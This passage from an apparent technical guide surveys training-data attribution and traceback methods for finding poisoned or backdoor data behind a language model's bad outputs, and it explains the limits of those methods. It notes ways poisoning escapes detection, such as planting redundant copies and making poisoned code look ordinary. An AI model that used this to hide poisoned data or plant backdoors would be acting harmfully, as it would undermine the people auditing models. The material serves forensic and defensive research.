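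TRAK also aims to predict the outputs of models trained on different subsets of the data, but it replaces most of the training runs with a calculation. It treats the trained network's output as a linear function of its weights, reduces the gradients to fewer dimensions by random projection, and corrects them for patterns common across the training data. Researchers usually average the scores over a few models or checkpoints. TRAK therefore resembles TrackStar in practice, although its standard version uses a different measure of the output and doesn't scale gradients to the same length.

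### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model, so they don't account for the order of the training data. Suppose a model starts with a guess of 0 and moves halfway towards each number it trains on. With the order 1, 2, 3, 10 it ends at about 6.06, and with the order 10, 1, 2, 3 it ends at 2.75. Skipping the 10 gives 2.125 in either case. The 10 therefore changes the result by 3.94 when it comes last and by 0.63 when it comes first.

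Unrolling methods account for this order by tracing each example's effect through the later updates. MAGIC does this exactly by repeating the training run, saving the intermediate states it needs, and working backwards from the query's loss to find how sensitive that loss is to each example's importance. This sensitivity is still a slope, so it may differ from the effect of removing an example completely.

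Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe a version of MAGIC in *Bergson*, their open-source attribution library. The computation this version requires grows in proportion to the length of training, but the storage grows only with the square root of that length, so a run four times as long needs about twice the storage.

SOURCE is an approximation that takes less compute. It divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and each example's gradient as constant within a segment. It needs only about one checkpoint per segment.

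Quirke and colleagues generally recommend the method closest to full unrolling that an investigator has the resources to run. The choice also depends on access. Someone with only a model's final weights can't unroll its pretraining, but can fine-tune the model on a suspect dataset and unroll that run.

### Choosing what to score

The formula scores training examples against the investigator's query, so a poorly chosen query will produce a misleading list. If a model has written an insecure database program for a customer in Tibet, the investigator wants to know what made it choose the insecure version. Using the program alone as the query will find text that supports any part of it, including its programming language and layout.

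The solution is to score the odd output and an ordinary output to the same prompt, and subtract:

contrast score = score for the odd output − score for the ordinary output.

Without TrackStar's scaling, this is the estimated influence on the log ratio of the two outputs' probabilities. Anything that makes both outputs more likely by the same factor cancels out.

Suppose a database tutorial scores 0.40 for the insecure program and 0.39 for a secure one (these numbers are invented). A forum post with code that pastes users' text straight into database commands, a common security flaw, scores 0.31 and 0.12. The tutorial ranks higher for the insecure program alone, but the forum post has the higher contrast score, which is the difference between the two scores: 0.19, compared with 0.01 for the tutorial. The contrast is clearest if the two programs differ only in the flawed lines.

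Sindlinger and colleagues compared the two approaches on grammar and factual knowledge. Scoring the correct sentence alone gave much the same ranking as the contrast for some kinds of query, such as facts and sentences beginning "there are". The contrast was essential for two other kinds, including words like "himself" that must agree with their subject.

If the behaviour depends on a cue, the investigator can calculate the contrast with and without the cue, then subtract the second result from the first. The scores of examples that encourage insecure code for every customer should then largely cancel out, leaving the examples that encourage it mainly when the prompt mentions Tibet.

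A general tendency, such as emergent misalignment, has no single odd output to score. Quirke and colleagues suggest generating several answers to each prompt and having a judge model rate how strongly each one shows the behaviour. The query then extends the two-answer contrast to all of these answers, giving positive weight to those rated above the group's average and negative weight to those below.

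For a factual error, the query should be the wrong answer the model gave, since scoring the right answer would find text that supports the truth. Chang and colleagues did this for 1,592 errors and found that 28.5% of the answers had support in the top-ranked passages. Many of these were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the answer key said Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park.

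A document's score also depends on how the tool combines its tokens. With the usual loss, a token that the model predicts with probability p contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 − p. A crucial word that the model has learned to predict with 99% probability therefore contributes very little, and the rest of the document can outweigh it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact. Changing the loss to −log(p/(1 − p)), which removes the 1 − p factor, moved one such document from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first. Combining this loss with scoring each document only by its highest-scoring tokens recovered 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents. A planted phrase may also take up only a few tokens of a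 long page, so the same changes could help find it.

### Running a text search alongside

An investigator should also run a text search as a baseline. The standard choice is BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, gives more weight to rare words, and adjusts for document length. It doesn't use the model. If an influence method returns mostly the same documents as BM25, the influence method's ranking is little evidence of anything beyond shared vocabulary.

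BM25 is often better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact. When Chang and colleagues searched an entire pretraining corpus, BM25 put a passage supporting the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of queries, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when they trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than 2.5 times as much as BM25's did, so the text that best states a fact is evidently not always the text that most affects the model.

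Contrast scores can be less useful with BM25, because subtracting removes the shared words. The contrast between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the two country names, so any sentence about France scores well. The investigator should therefore also use BM25 to search for the whole odd output. Many search programs ignore common words such as "not" and "himself" by default. If the odd and ordinary outputs differ in such a word, the investigator should turn that setting off.

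### What the tools could handle by late 2026

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. To reduce computation, they processed dozens of queries together and, in some searches, considered only documents that shared distinctive words with the query. Like text matching, this filter could miss the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment.

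Later tools handle larger models on less hardware. Bergson includes the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present *dattri-LLM*, a faster library that can run gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 GPUs.

| Work | Method | Model size | Training data scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | EK-FAC | 52 billion parameters | Part of the pretraining corpus |
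| Chang and colleagues | TrackStar | 8 billion | All 160 billion tokens of the pretraining corpus |
| Quirke and colleagues | MAGIC | 7 billion | 130 million fine-tuning tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | EK-FAC | 110 billion | 512 passages of 512 tokens |

The largest model and the largest corpus in the table come from different projects. The test on the 110-billion-parameter model measured speed on about 260,000 tokens, while Chang and colleagues scored about 600,000 times as much text with a much smaller model. Quirke and colleagues also report that Bergson, running on one machine with eight A100 chips, could handle a 72-billion-parameter model with gradient similarity but only a 14-billion-parameter model with EK-FAC.

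Many investigators will therefore have to score a sample of the corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues, who trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, scored samples of about 5 million sentences. A random sample of a large corpus would miss most of the poisoned documents. If lineage records or a checkpoint comparison point to a particular website or fine-tuning dataset, scoring all of its documents is a better use of the same computing power.

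## How far influence scores can be trusted

An investigator who scores training examples usually wants to know what the model would have done without them. For simple models, the influence formula predicts this well. Neural networks violate several of its assumptions, and in some tests researchers found almost no relationship between an example's score and how the model changed when they removed the example and retrained.

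### What a score measures in a neural network

The influence formula assumes that training finds the one best set of weights. But training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and many sets of weights may fit the data about equally well. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the formula is undefined under these conditions. The usual fixes, the Gauss-Newton matrix and damping, change what the score measures.

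Damping can change the ranking. Suppose document A affects the query through a direction in which the loss has a curvature of 0.1, and document B through a direction with a curvature of 1. If the product of the document and query gradients is 1 for A and 4 for B, then without damping A scores 1/0.1 = 10 and B scores 4/1 = 4. A damping constant of 1 raises the curvatures to 1.1 and 2, so A scores about 0.9 and B scores 2. Two investigators with the same model, data and query could suspect different documents because their software has different default damping constants.

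In 2020 Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence scores with the results of retraining neural networks and concluded that the scores were often "fragile" and "erroneous". Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the reasons. They trained networks on several tasks, deleted 20 randomly chosen examples one at a time, and retrained after each deletion. They divided the mismatch between scores and retraining into five parts:

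1. Retraining starts again from the initial weights, whereas the formula describes a small change to the finished model.
2. Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the original ones.
3. If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model for reasons unrelated to the missing example.
4. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
5. The software only approximates the inverse of the Hessian.

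The different starting point, the damping and the unfinished training caused most of the mismatch in the neural networks. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the scores and the results of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12 for five networks, which is about what unrelated numbers would give. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, the two agreed closely.

Bae and colleagues found that the scores better match another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. It describes what would happen if someone adjusted the trained model to do worse on one example while keeping its weights and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. The scores' rank correlation with this quantity was between 0.52 and 0.99 for the same five networks.

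Bae and colleagues argue that this quantity is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which is a good reason to use influence scores to decide which documents to read first. But a claim that certain documents caused a behaviour is about what a different training run would have produced, and a small adjustment to the finished model may not show that.

### Random variation between training runs

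Training starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, which changes when a document is removed from the data. If an investigator trains one model with the document and one without it, the difference between them reflects both the document's effect and chance.

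Random variation between training runs can easily be larger than the effect of removing a document. Suppose the loss on the query has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, and removing a document changes the average loss by 0.01. The investigator would need about 1,600 runs with the document and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out comparisons are "not broken, just noisy". They argue that a low correlation between scores and individual retraining runs doesn't prove the scores wrong, because they may still predict the average effect over many runs. This weakens the case against influence functions, but also means that retraining once is an almost useless check on a single document's score.

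The average can also hide important effects. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted curves to a few points, removing one point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. An investigator normally has one finished model to explain, and a document with a small average effect could still have made a large difference in the run that produced that model.

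Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend influence functions mathematically. They prove that if training continues long enough, the results of unrolling approach those of the influence formula, even when the loss has many minima. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. The proof requires training to settle at a local minimum with steadily shrinking steps, so it doesn't directly cover a language model whose training stopped early.

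*f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and a third method gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed. Averaging scores over several runs would help, but an investigator rarely has more than one pretraining run of the same model. Repeating a fine-tuning run is much more realistic.

Influence scores are also harder to trust in reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers systems in which changing one training event also changes the data that come later. If OpenAI had removed one rewarded answer about goblins, the model might have written different answers from then on. A score calculated from the saved training log would leave out the effect of those different answers.

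### When several examples do the same work

Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, and the model again learns their mean, which is 5.2. Removing one 10 lowers the mean to 4, a change of 1.2. Removing both lowers it to 2, a change of 3.2. The effect of removing both is more than twice that of removing one, because when only one is removed, the remaining copy partly makes up for its loss.

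The influence formula estimates a change of 0.96 for each 10. The standard score for a group is the sum of its members' scores, which here is 1.92, or 60% of the real change. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that a simple sum can't capture interactions between examples. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports that earlier research found such sums tend to underestimate a group's true influence.

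The gap can be much larger for a backdoor. In the invented figures for the planted hat, five examples together raised the model's margin by 7.0, but the fifth added only 0.3. Removing any one of the five would lower the margin by 0.3, so their individual effects sum to 1.5, about a fifth of the 7.0. Even a perfect estimate of this leave-one-out effect would make each planted example look unimportant.

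An attacker can create this redundancy by planting more documents than necessary. Souly and colleagues poisoned some of their models with 500 documents, although 250 were enough. Removing any one of the 500 would almost certainly have left the backdoor intact.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* acknowledges that influence functions may miss this kind of redundancy. To check the scores, the researchers trained 270 small language models, each with a different group of data removed. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data, so adding up scores is least reliable for large groups.

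Investigators can partly solve this by grouping near-identical documents, or all the documents from one source, and ranking the groups by total score. The totals will probably still be too low, but 250 low-scoring documents are easier to notice as a group. A group can also get a high total just because it is large, so the investigator should compare each one with random groups of the same size.

### Correcting scores that are too small

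*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a correction for examples that supply much of the loss's curvature. For common simple models, it divides the ordinary influence score by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, roughly its share of the curvature in the direction it pushes the weights. For example, if the model estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, each number has a leverage of 1/4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 2. The ordinary score estimates this change as 1.5, and dividing by 3/4 gives the true value of 2.

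The correction can be large for an unusual example. If a planted picture supplies 90% of the curvature in its direction, its ordinary score is a tenth of the corrected one. Ordinary scores may therefore miss a poisoned example that resembles little else in the data.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction with logistic regression on five datasets of images, text and sound. They removed groups of examples making up between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, refitted the model and compared the actual change with the predictions. The ordinary scores usually predicted too small a change, while the corrected ones were close. The ordinary scores often ranked the groups correctly, but not for pictures of cats and dogs.

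In a separate poisoning test, the researchers took a picture from the test set, mislabelled it (a car as a truck, for example) and added it to the training data. They then estimated how much removing the picture would change the model's answer for that same picture. The corrected scores were much closer to the real effect than the ordinary ones, which tended to be too small.

This test used one poisoned picture at a time, and the correction helps much less when an attacker plants many copies. For the average of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, it correctly calculates that removing either 10 lowers the average by 1.2, but these two scores add up to 2.4, while removing both lowers it by 3.2. If an attacker plants 250 identical documents, each supplies at most 1/250 of the curvature in its direction, so the correction raises its score by at most about 0.4%. Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee of accuracy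 assumes that different examples push the weights in mostly unrelated directions, but identical copies push them in the same direction.

They tested only logistic regression and say they don't expect the method to be a secure general defence against poisoning. An attacker who knows how an investigator will score the data may be able to manipulate the scores.

### A test with known answers

When researchers check influence scores by reading the top-ranked documents, it is easy for them to find a plausible connection to the query. Sindlinger and colleagues instead tested influence functions on cases where they had first identified the relevant training data by experiment. They did this in three steps:

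1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and removed the sentences that contained it from a copy of the corpus.
2. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
3. They scored a sample of the full corpus for those questions and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the property.

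Each of the four grammatical constructions depends on particular words or sentence types. The facts came from BEAR, a set of 7,731 relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The researchers used only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training data. This left 601 facts for the model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 3,221 for the one trained on Wikipedia.

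The table compares the best result from gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC with that of BM25 text search. The grammar results are for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus.

| Property | Example | Best influence method: share of top ten with the property | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity word | There are few cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About the same |
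| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was the best influence method for all four grammatical constructions, TrackStar was best for facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. For reflexives, however, an investigator would have done better by searching for "himself" than by using influence scores. Taken alone, K-FAC's result for "there" would give an investigator far too much confidence in its results for other behaviours.

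A sentence without the chosen property may still have influenced the model. Many high-scoring sentences in the grammar tests were related to the construction. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". The percentages therefore measure how often the methods found the expected kind of evidence, and they probably understate how often they found something relevant.

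The results for facts are harder to interpret. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten named only one of the two things that the fact connects, and 19% named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think the fragments ranked highly because they had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

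Some of the sentences that mentioned only one of the names may have mattered. To make the reduced corpus, the researchers also removed these sentences, unless the name was very common. The top-ten count treated them as misses, even though the fact disappeared after they were removed with the others.

Chance may also have affected the results for facts. The Common Corpus model got 52 facts right that the model without the relevant data got wrong. But accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, or about 22 of the 601 facts, so the model without the data must have got about 30 facts right that the Common Corpus model got wrong. The same calculation for Wikipedia gives about 160 facts gained, compared with 261 lost.

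Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers. Without "Warsaw" in the data, for example, the model is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained with only one random seed and ordered the data differently for the two models, so some gains and losses of facts may be due to chance. If a fact was lost by chance, no sentences caused the loss, so an influence method has none to find. Such losses would lower the measured accuracy.

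The models were also small, with the same design as OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2, and the researchers chose properties that should depend on particular sentences. A general tendency such as emergent misalignment may be harder to trace, because it can come from thousands of examples that look nothing like the output.

The results still show why an investigator should not accuse someone based on a list of top-ranked documents. If somebody planted a false story linking a company to a crime, most of the top ten documents might mention the company or the crime but come from people who had nothing to do with the story. Sindlinger and colleagues list "unwarranted blame" among the risks of relying on these scores.

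### Searching for a concept instead of an answer

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that part of the problem comes from using a harmful answer as the query, because many of its words have nothing to do with the harm.

In one demonstration, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of ordinary and misaligned opinions. When they asked it about revenge, it recommended using a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples on topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food. The researchers' own method found examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, mostly from the misaligned half of the data.

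Their method uses the model's activations, the numbers it calculates between receiving an input and producing an output. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil". Concept Influence measures how far the activations point in that direction and replaces the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of this measurement, ∇a(q):

score = ∇a(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

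The rest of the formula stays the same. The score now measures how strongly a training example affects the trait, so the mention of free speech should matter much less.

Kowal and colleagues compared Concept Influence with ordinary influence functions by fine-tuning two models on four datasets, which covered opinions, medical advice, code and mathematics. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmful or wrong. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models, and asked a judge model to rate how evil the answers were from 0 to 100. Removing the examples that Concept Influence scored highest reduced the rating more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure-code dataset produced a rating of only about 1, but training on a small, high-scoring part of it produced a rating about ten times as high.

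These experiments are better evidence than a list of plausible-looking documents, because retraining confirmed that the high-scoring groups mattered. But a random choice would also have picked a harmful example half the time. In a corpus of 300 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, a method that did well on this test could still rank thousands of harmless documents above the poisoned ones.

Kowal and colleagues also tested a shortcut that compares each example's activations directly with the trait's direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds. It worked well when the training examples resembled the bad behaviour, but sometimes failed completely when wrong answers to mathematics problems had made the model more evil. The shortcut gave the best results when the team filtered a real collection of assistant conversations. In that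 test, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the team kept very little of the data.

Concept Influence requires the investigator to decide in advance which trait explains the behaviour. This works well for a broad tendency the investigator can describe, but less well for an odd output whose meaning is unclear. A search for "evil" will produce a ranked list whether or not evil is the right description.

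### Different methods can blame different data

Even methods that use gradients and curvature in the same way may give different influence scores. The correlation between scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions was only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods, of which four used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate text-embedding models, and three used shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and compared how the methods ranked 1,000 randomly chosen documents for each combination of model and dataset.

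Methods from different families agreed poorly. The rank correlation between gradient methods and text-embedding methods was negligible. The pattern was similar across models, so one unusual model doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Between families of methods, accuracy exceeded 65% only for shared-word methods paired with text-embedding methods. Within a family, it was often higher, even when the rank correlation was low.

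The higher accuracy within families is limited evidence that a method ranks documents correctly. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranked every document in reverse order would still get a perfect score. Such a method wouldn't help an investigator who needs to know which documents rank highest.

The researchers also read some of the documents the methods matched. Text search often matched documents because of instructions repeated throughout the data. Methods based on gradients or internal states sometimes grouped refusals of dangerous requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff, perhaps because both are standard replies. Either kind of match could lead an investigator to the wrong part of a dataset.

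The study didn't retrain models to check which method was right. Most of the 1,000 random documents probably had little effect on any given answer, so the methods may disagree partly about how to rank documents that hardly matter. But the methods grouped in a similar way on a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim and ignore the others. Suppose a company wants to blame a particular supplier, and each method has a 5% chance of ranking that supplier's data first by accident. If the company tries four independent methods, there is a 19% chance that at least one will do so. With 12 methods, the chance is 46%. An honest investigator can also be misled by trying several methods and remembering only the one with the clearest result.

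### Checks before relying on a score

Anyone who wants to use influence scores as evidence should be able to meet these conditions:

1. **The choices came first.** The investigator chose the query, the method and the settings before seeing any rankings, and reports the result of every method tried, including text search.
2. **The ranking is stable.** The main suspects stay near the top when the investigator changes the damping by a factor of ten, uses a neighbouring checkpoint or rewords the query. If the behaviour came from fine-tuning, they also stay there when somebody repeats the fine-tuning with another random seed.
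3. **The method passes a test with known answers.** The investigator adds some harmless examples that teach an invented habit to a copy of the fine-tuning data, trains on it and checks whether the method finds them. There should be about as many as the suspected poisoned examples, and they should be about as hard to recognise. A good published accuracy figure isn't enough. The usual one, the linear datamodelling score, tests how well a method ranks the average effects of training on random subsets, which may reveal little about a small planted group.
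4. **The suspects are specific to the behaviour.** They score much lower for ordinary outputs and unrelated questions. A document that ranks highly for everything may just have an unusually large gradient.
5. **The investigator has looked at groups.** The results include totals for near-identical documents and for each source, compared with random groups of the same size.
6. **The coverage is clear.** The investigator states how much of the training data the method scored and how they chose the sample.
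7. **The scores make a prediction.** Before any retraining, the investigator writes down which documents to remove, how much the behaviour should change, and how much it should change after removing the same number of random documents.

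## Tracing suspect data and testing it by removal and retraining

Traceback methods start from an observed bad output and identify a definite set of training examples that may have caused it, whereas a ranking of examples has no natural cut-off between the suspects and the rest. The investigator can then retrain the model without that set. If the behaviour disappears, but persists when the investigator instead removes the same number of other examples, the suspect data helped to cause it.

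### Ruling out harmless data

Poison Forensics, which Shan and colleagues introduced in 2022, finds poisoned examples by ruling out harmless ones. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Group the training examples by how similar their gradients are.
2. Adjust the model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never trained on one of the groups. Researchers call this approximate unlearning.
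3. If the model still gives the bad output, treat that group as harmless and set it aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples until there is nothing more to rule out.

Unlike a ranking, this procedure checks whether the data affect the output. But it can miss redundant poison. If an attacker plants twice as many documents as necessary and they fall into two equal groups, unlearning either group leaves the backdoor working, so the method may treat both as harmless. Rose and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, even exact unlearning fails when an attacker puts the same poison into two contributors' data.

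In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested Poison Forensics on code-completion models. It missed between 17% and 89% of the planted files, depending on the attack and the type of security flaw. They think it missed these files because the poisoned code looked too ordinary to form a separate group. They were comparing it with their own method, so an independent test would be useful.

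### Finding examples the model has already learned

Once a model has learned a backdoor, it usually predicts the poisoned examples well, so their gradients are small, which makes their influence scores small too. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) argue in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* that this is why many influence methods overlook the examples that matter most.

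Their remedy is to divide out the length of each gradient, as TrackStar also does. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of the bad output is (1, 0). A planted example has the gradient (0.1, 0), and an ordinary one has (1, 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives the planted example a score of 0.1 and the ordinary one a score of 1. After division by the gradients' lengths, the scores are 1 and about 0.45, so the planted example comes first. The full method, gradient aggregated similarity, does this at several checkpoints and adds the results:

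score = η₁ cos₁ + η₂ cos₂ + … + ηₜ cosₜ.

Here cosₜ is the cosine similarity between the two gradients at checkpoint t, which measures how closely their directions match, and ηₜ is the training step size there.

In one experiment, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained a classifier to separate frogs from a combined class of aeroplanes and handwritten zeros. The training data contained 150 zeros and 10,000 other pictures. Given a new handwritten zero, the older methods consistently failed to rank the 150 training zeros highly. The correction improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 25 times. Against real attacks, the new method often found every malicious example without flagging a clean one.

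The zeros, however, were ordinary pictures with correct labels. The method found them because they were a small group with a strong effect, and much harmless data also fits that description.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also use the scores to decide whether an output was the target of an attack, and the same difficulty arises there. They look for outputs with an unusual number of highly influential training examples, reasoning that an attacker who can add only a few examples needs each one to have a strong effect. But they also point out that neural networks can learn a rare case from one or two examples. A rare natural case could therefore look like an attack.

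### Changing the query to see which scores fall

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single picture that the poisoned model gets wrong. It calculates each training example's influence on the wrong answer, then gives the picture a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it. This breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen label, so the influence of the poisoned examples should fall. The influence of clean examples changes less predictably. The method repeats this with many alterations and flags an example if its influence falls sharply under nearly all of them.

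Li and colleagues tested the method on two sets of 50,000 small pictures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three attacks. One attack adds a visible patch, and another adds a faint pattern across the whole picture. The third, Witches' Brew, subtly changes correctly labelled pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. After they removed the flagged examples and retrained the model, every attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. The next-best methods achieved this in only three of the six cases.

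Most of the flagged pictures were harmless, though. The last column of the table is an estimate calculated from the published averages over three random seeds.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned pictures | Share found | Share of flagged pictures that were poisoned | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 500 | 100% | 13.3% | about 3,260 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% | about 2,840 |
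| CIFAR-10, patch | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% | about 2,320 |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 125 | 100% | 2.9% | about 4,190 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% | about 3,640 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% | about 570 |

A developer who only wants to repair the model can accept losing 3,000 harmless pictures, but an investigator who suspected everyone behind a flagged picture would mostly be suspecting innocent people.

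Tracing from several bad outputs instead of one can reduce the false alarms. When the patch attack was tested on a larger set of photographs, 49% of the flagged pictures were poisoned if the trace started from one misclassified picture, and about 67% if it started from five. Starting from ten gave almost no further improvement.

Tracing should also start from a bad output rather than a suspicious training example. When Li and colleagues used a known poisoned picture as the query on CIFAR-10, the method found only 8.4% of the Witches' Brew pictures, and the attack still worked after retraining. Starting from a known poisoned picture did succeed on CIFAR-100.

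### Searching for code that does the same thing

Gao and colleagues designed their method, CodeTracer, for developers who still have the fine-tuning data but didn't save any gradients. It has three stages:

1. A language model reads the insecure code and writes a structured summary of it, including the type of flaw, its general form and other ways to write it.
2. A search program splits each training file into functions, compares their meaning with that of the insecure code, and keeps the 500 closest files.
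3. A language model reads each of these files with the summary and decides whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The team tested three flaws: displaying a web page template without making its contents safe, turning off the check that a website is genuine, and opening a network service to every connection. They fine-tuned a code model on 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for one attack that needs several variants of each file. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files CodeTracer flagged cut the attacks' success rates from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%.

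CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test, so with 20 planted files, only 22% to 44% of the flagged files were planted. With 8 million clean files, the miss rate stayed at 2% or below. The team reports a false positive rate of 0.00 for that test, but this would round to 0.00 even if CodeTracer had flagged every clean file among its 500 candidates.

All three flaws also occur in ordinary code. For example, programmers sometimes turn off the website check to get past an error message and forget to turn it back on. The judge model assesses only whether a file contains the same unsafe behaviour, so it cannot distinguish a careless programmer's file from an attacker's. CodeTracer still labels every match "backdoored", and it would probably flag some files even in a corpus that nobody had poisoned.

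CodeTracer tries to explain a model's behaviour by finding training files that resemble its output, without examining the model. Only retraining can show whether those files affected the output. Like text matching, CodeTracer would be little help with emergent misalignment.

### What traceback assumes about harmless data

Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for organisations that train a model together without showing one another their data. It identifies a contributor instead of individual examples. For each contributor, it averages the scores of the k examples whose gradients best match the bad output's gradient.

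Suppose a contributor has 5,000 examples. Five are poisoned and have a similarity of 0.9 each, and the rest have a similarity of 0.1. The average over all 5,000 is 0.1008, which would attract no attention, but the average over the five most similar examples is 0.9.

The method assumes, as Rose and colleagues state, that harmless examples don't push the model strongly enough towards the bad output to explain it. This is reasonable for a planted password, because nothing else in the data would teach the model to respond to it, but wrong for a natural trigger such as the tennis ball, because harmless examples taught the model to respond to it.

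To decide when a score is high enough to justify an accusation, the team trained models on clean data and scored their ordinary mistakes. They then chose a threshold that only 0.1% of these scores would exceed. Other investigators could do the same, but the mistakes they score should resemble the behaviour they are investigating. Random errors may include few strong natural triggers, so a threshold based on them could be too low for a case like the tennis ball.

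UTrace's tests also spread the different kinds of examples almost evenly over ten contributors, but real data are rarely so balanced. If one hospital supplies nearly all the scans of a rare disease, its data will probably rank first whenever a model wrongly diagnoses that disease, whether or not the hospital did anything wrong. In corpus skew, one source often supplies most of the examples of something. Gao and colleagues mention data imbalance as another possible cause of bad code, but study only backdoors.

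These methods can therefore help identify suspect data when an attack has happened, but they are much less informative about whether one happened.

### Designing the removal test

Suppose traceback has produced 2,000 suspicious forum posts in a fine-tuning dataset. The investigator fine-tunes the model on three versions of the data:

- the full dataset
- the dataset without the 2,000 suspects
- the dataset without 2,000 randomly chosen forum posts of similar length and subject

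The models trained on the full dataset should reproduce the behaviour. If they don't, the retraining differs from the original in some important way, and the test can't show anything about the suspects. Otherwise, the estimated effect is

effect = rate after random removal − rate after removing the suspects.

The random removal matters because training on less data can itself change a model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most encouraged or discouraged a 7-billion-parameter model to refuse dangerous requests. On HarmBench, a standard safety test where higher scores are better, the unmodified model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered this to 0.825, which alone would have looked like a small success because influence functions predict a drop. But deleting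 those that supposedly discouraged refusal also gave 0.825, and deleting random examples gave 0.806.

The investigator also needs to train each version with several random seeds. Using the same seeds for all three versions helps, because the models then start from the same weights and train on the shared examples in the same order. Giving the removed examples a weight of zero, instead of deleting them from the file, keeps the other examples in their original positions.

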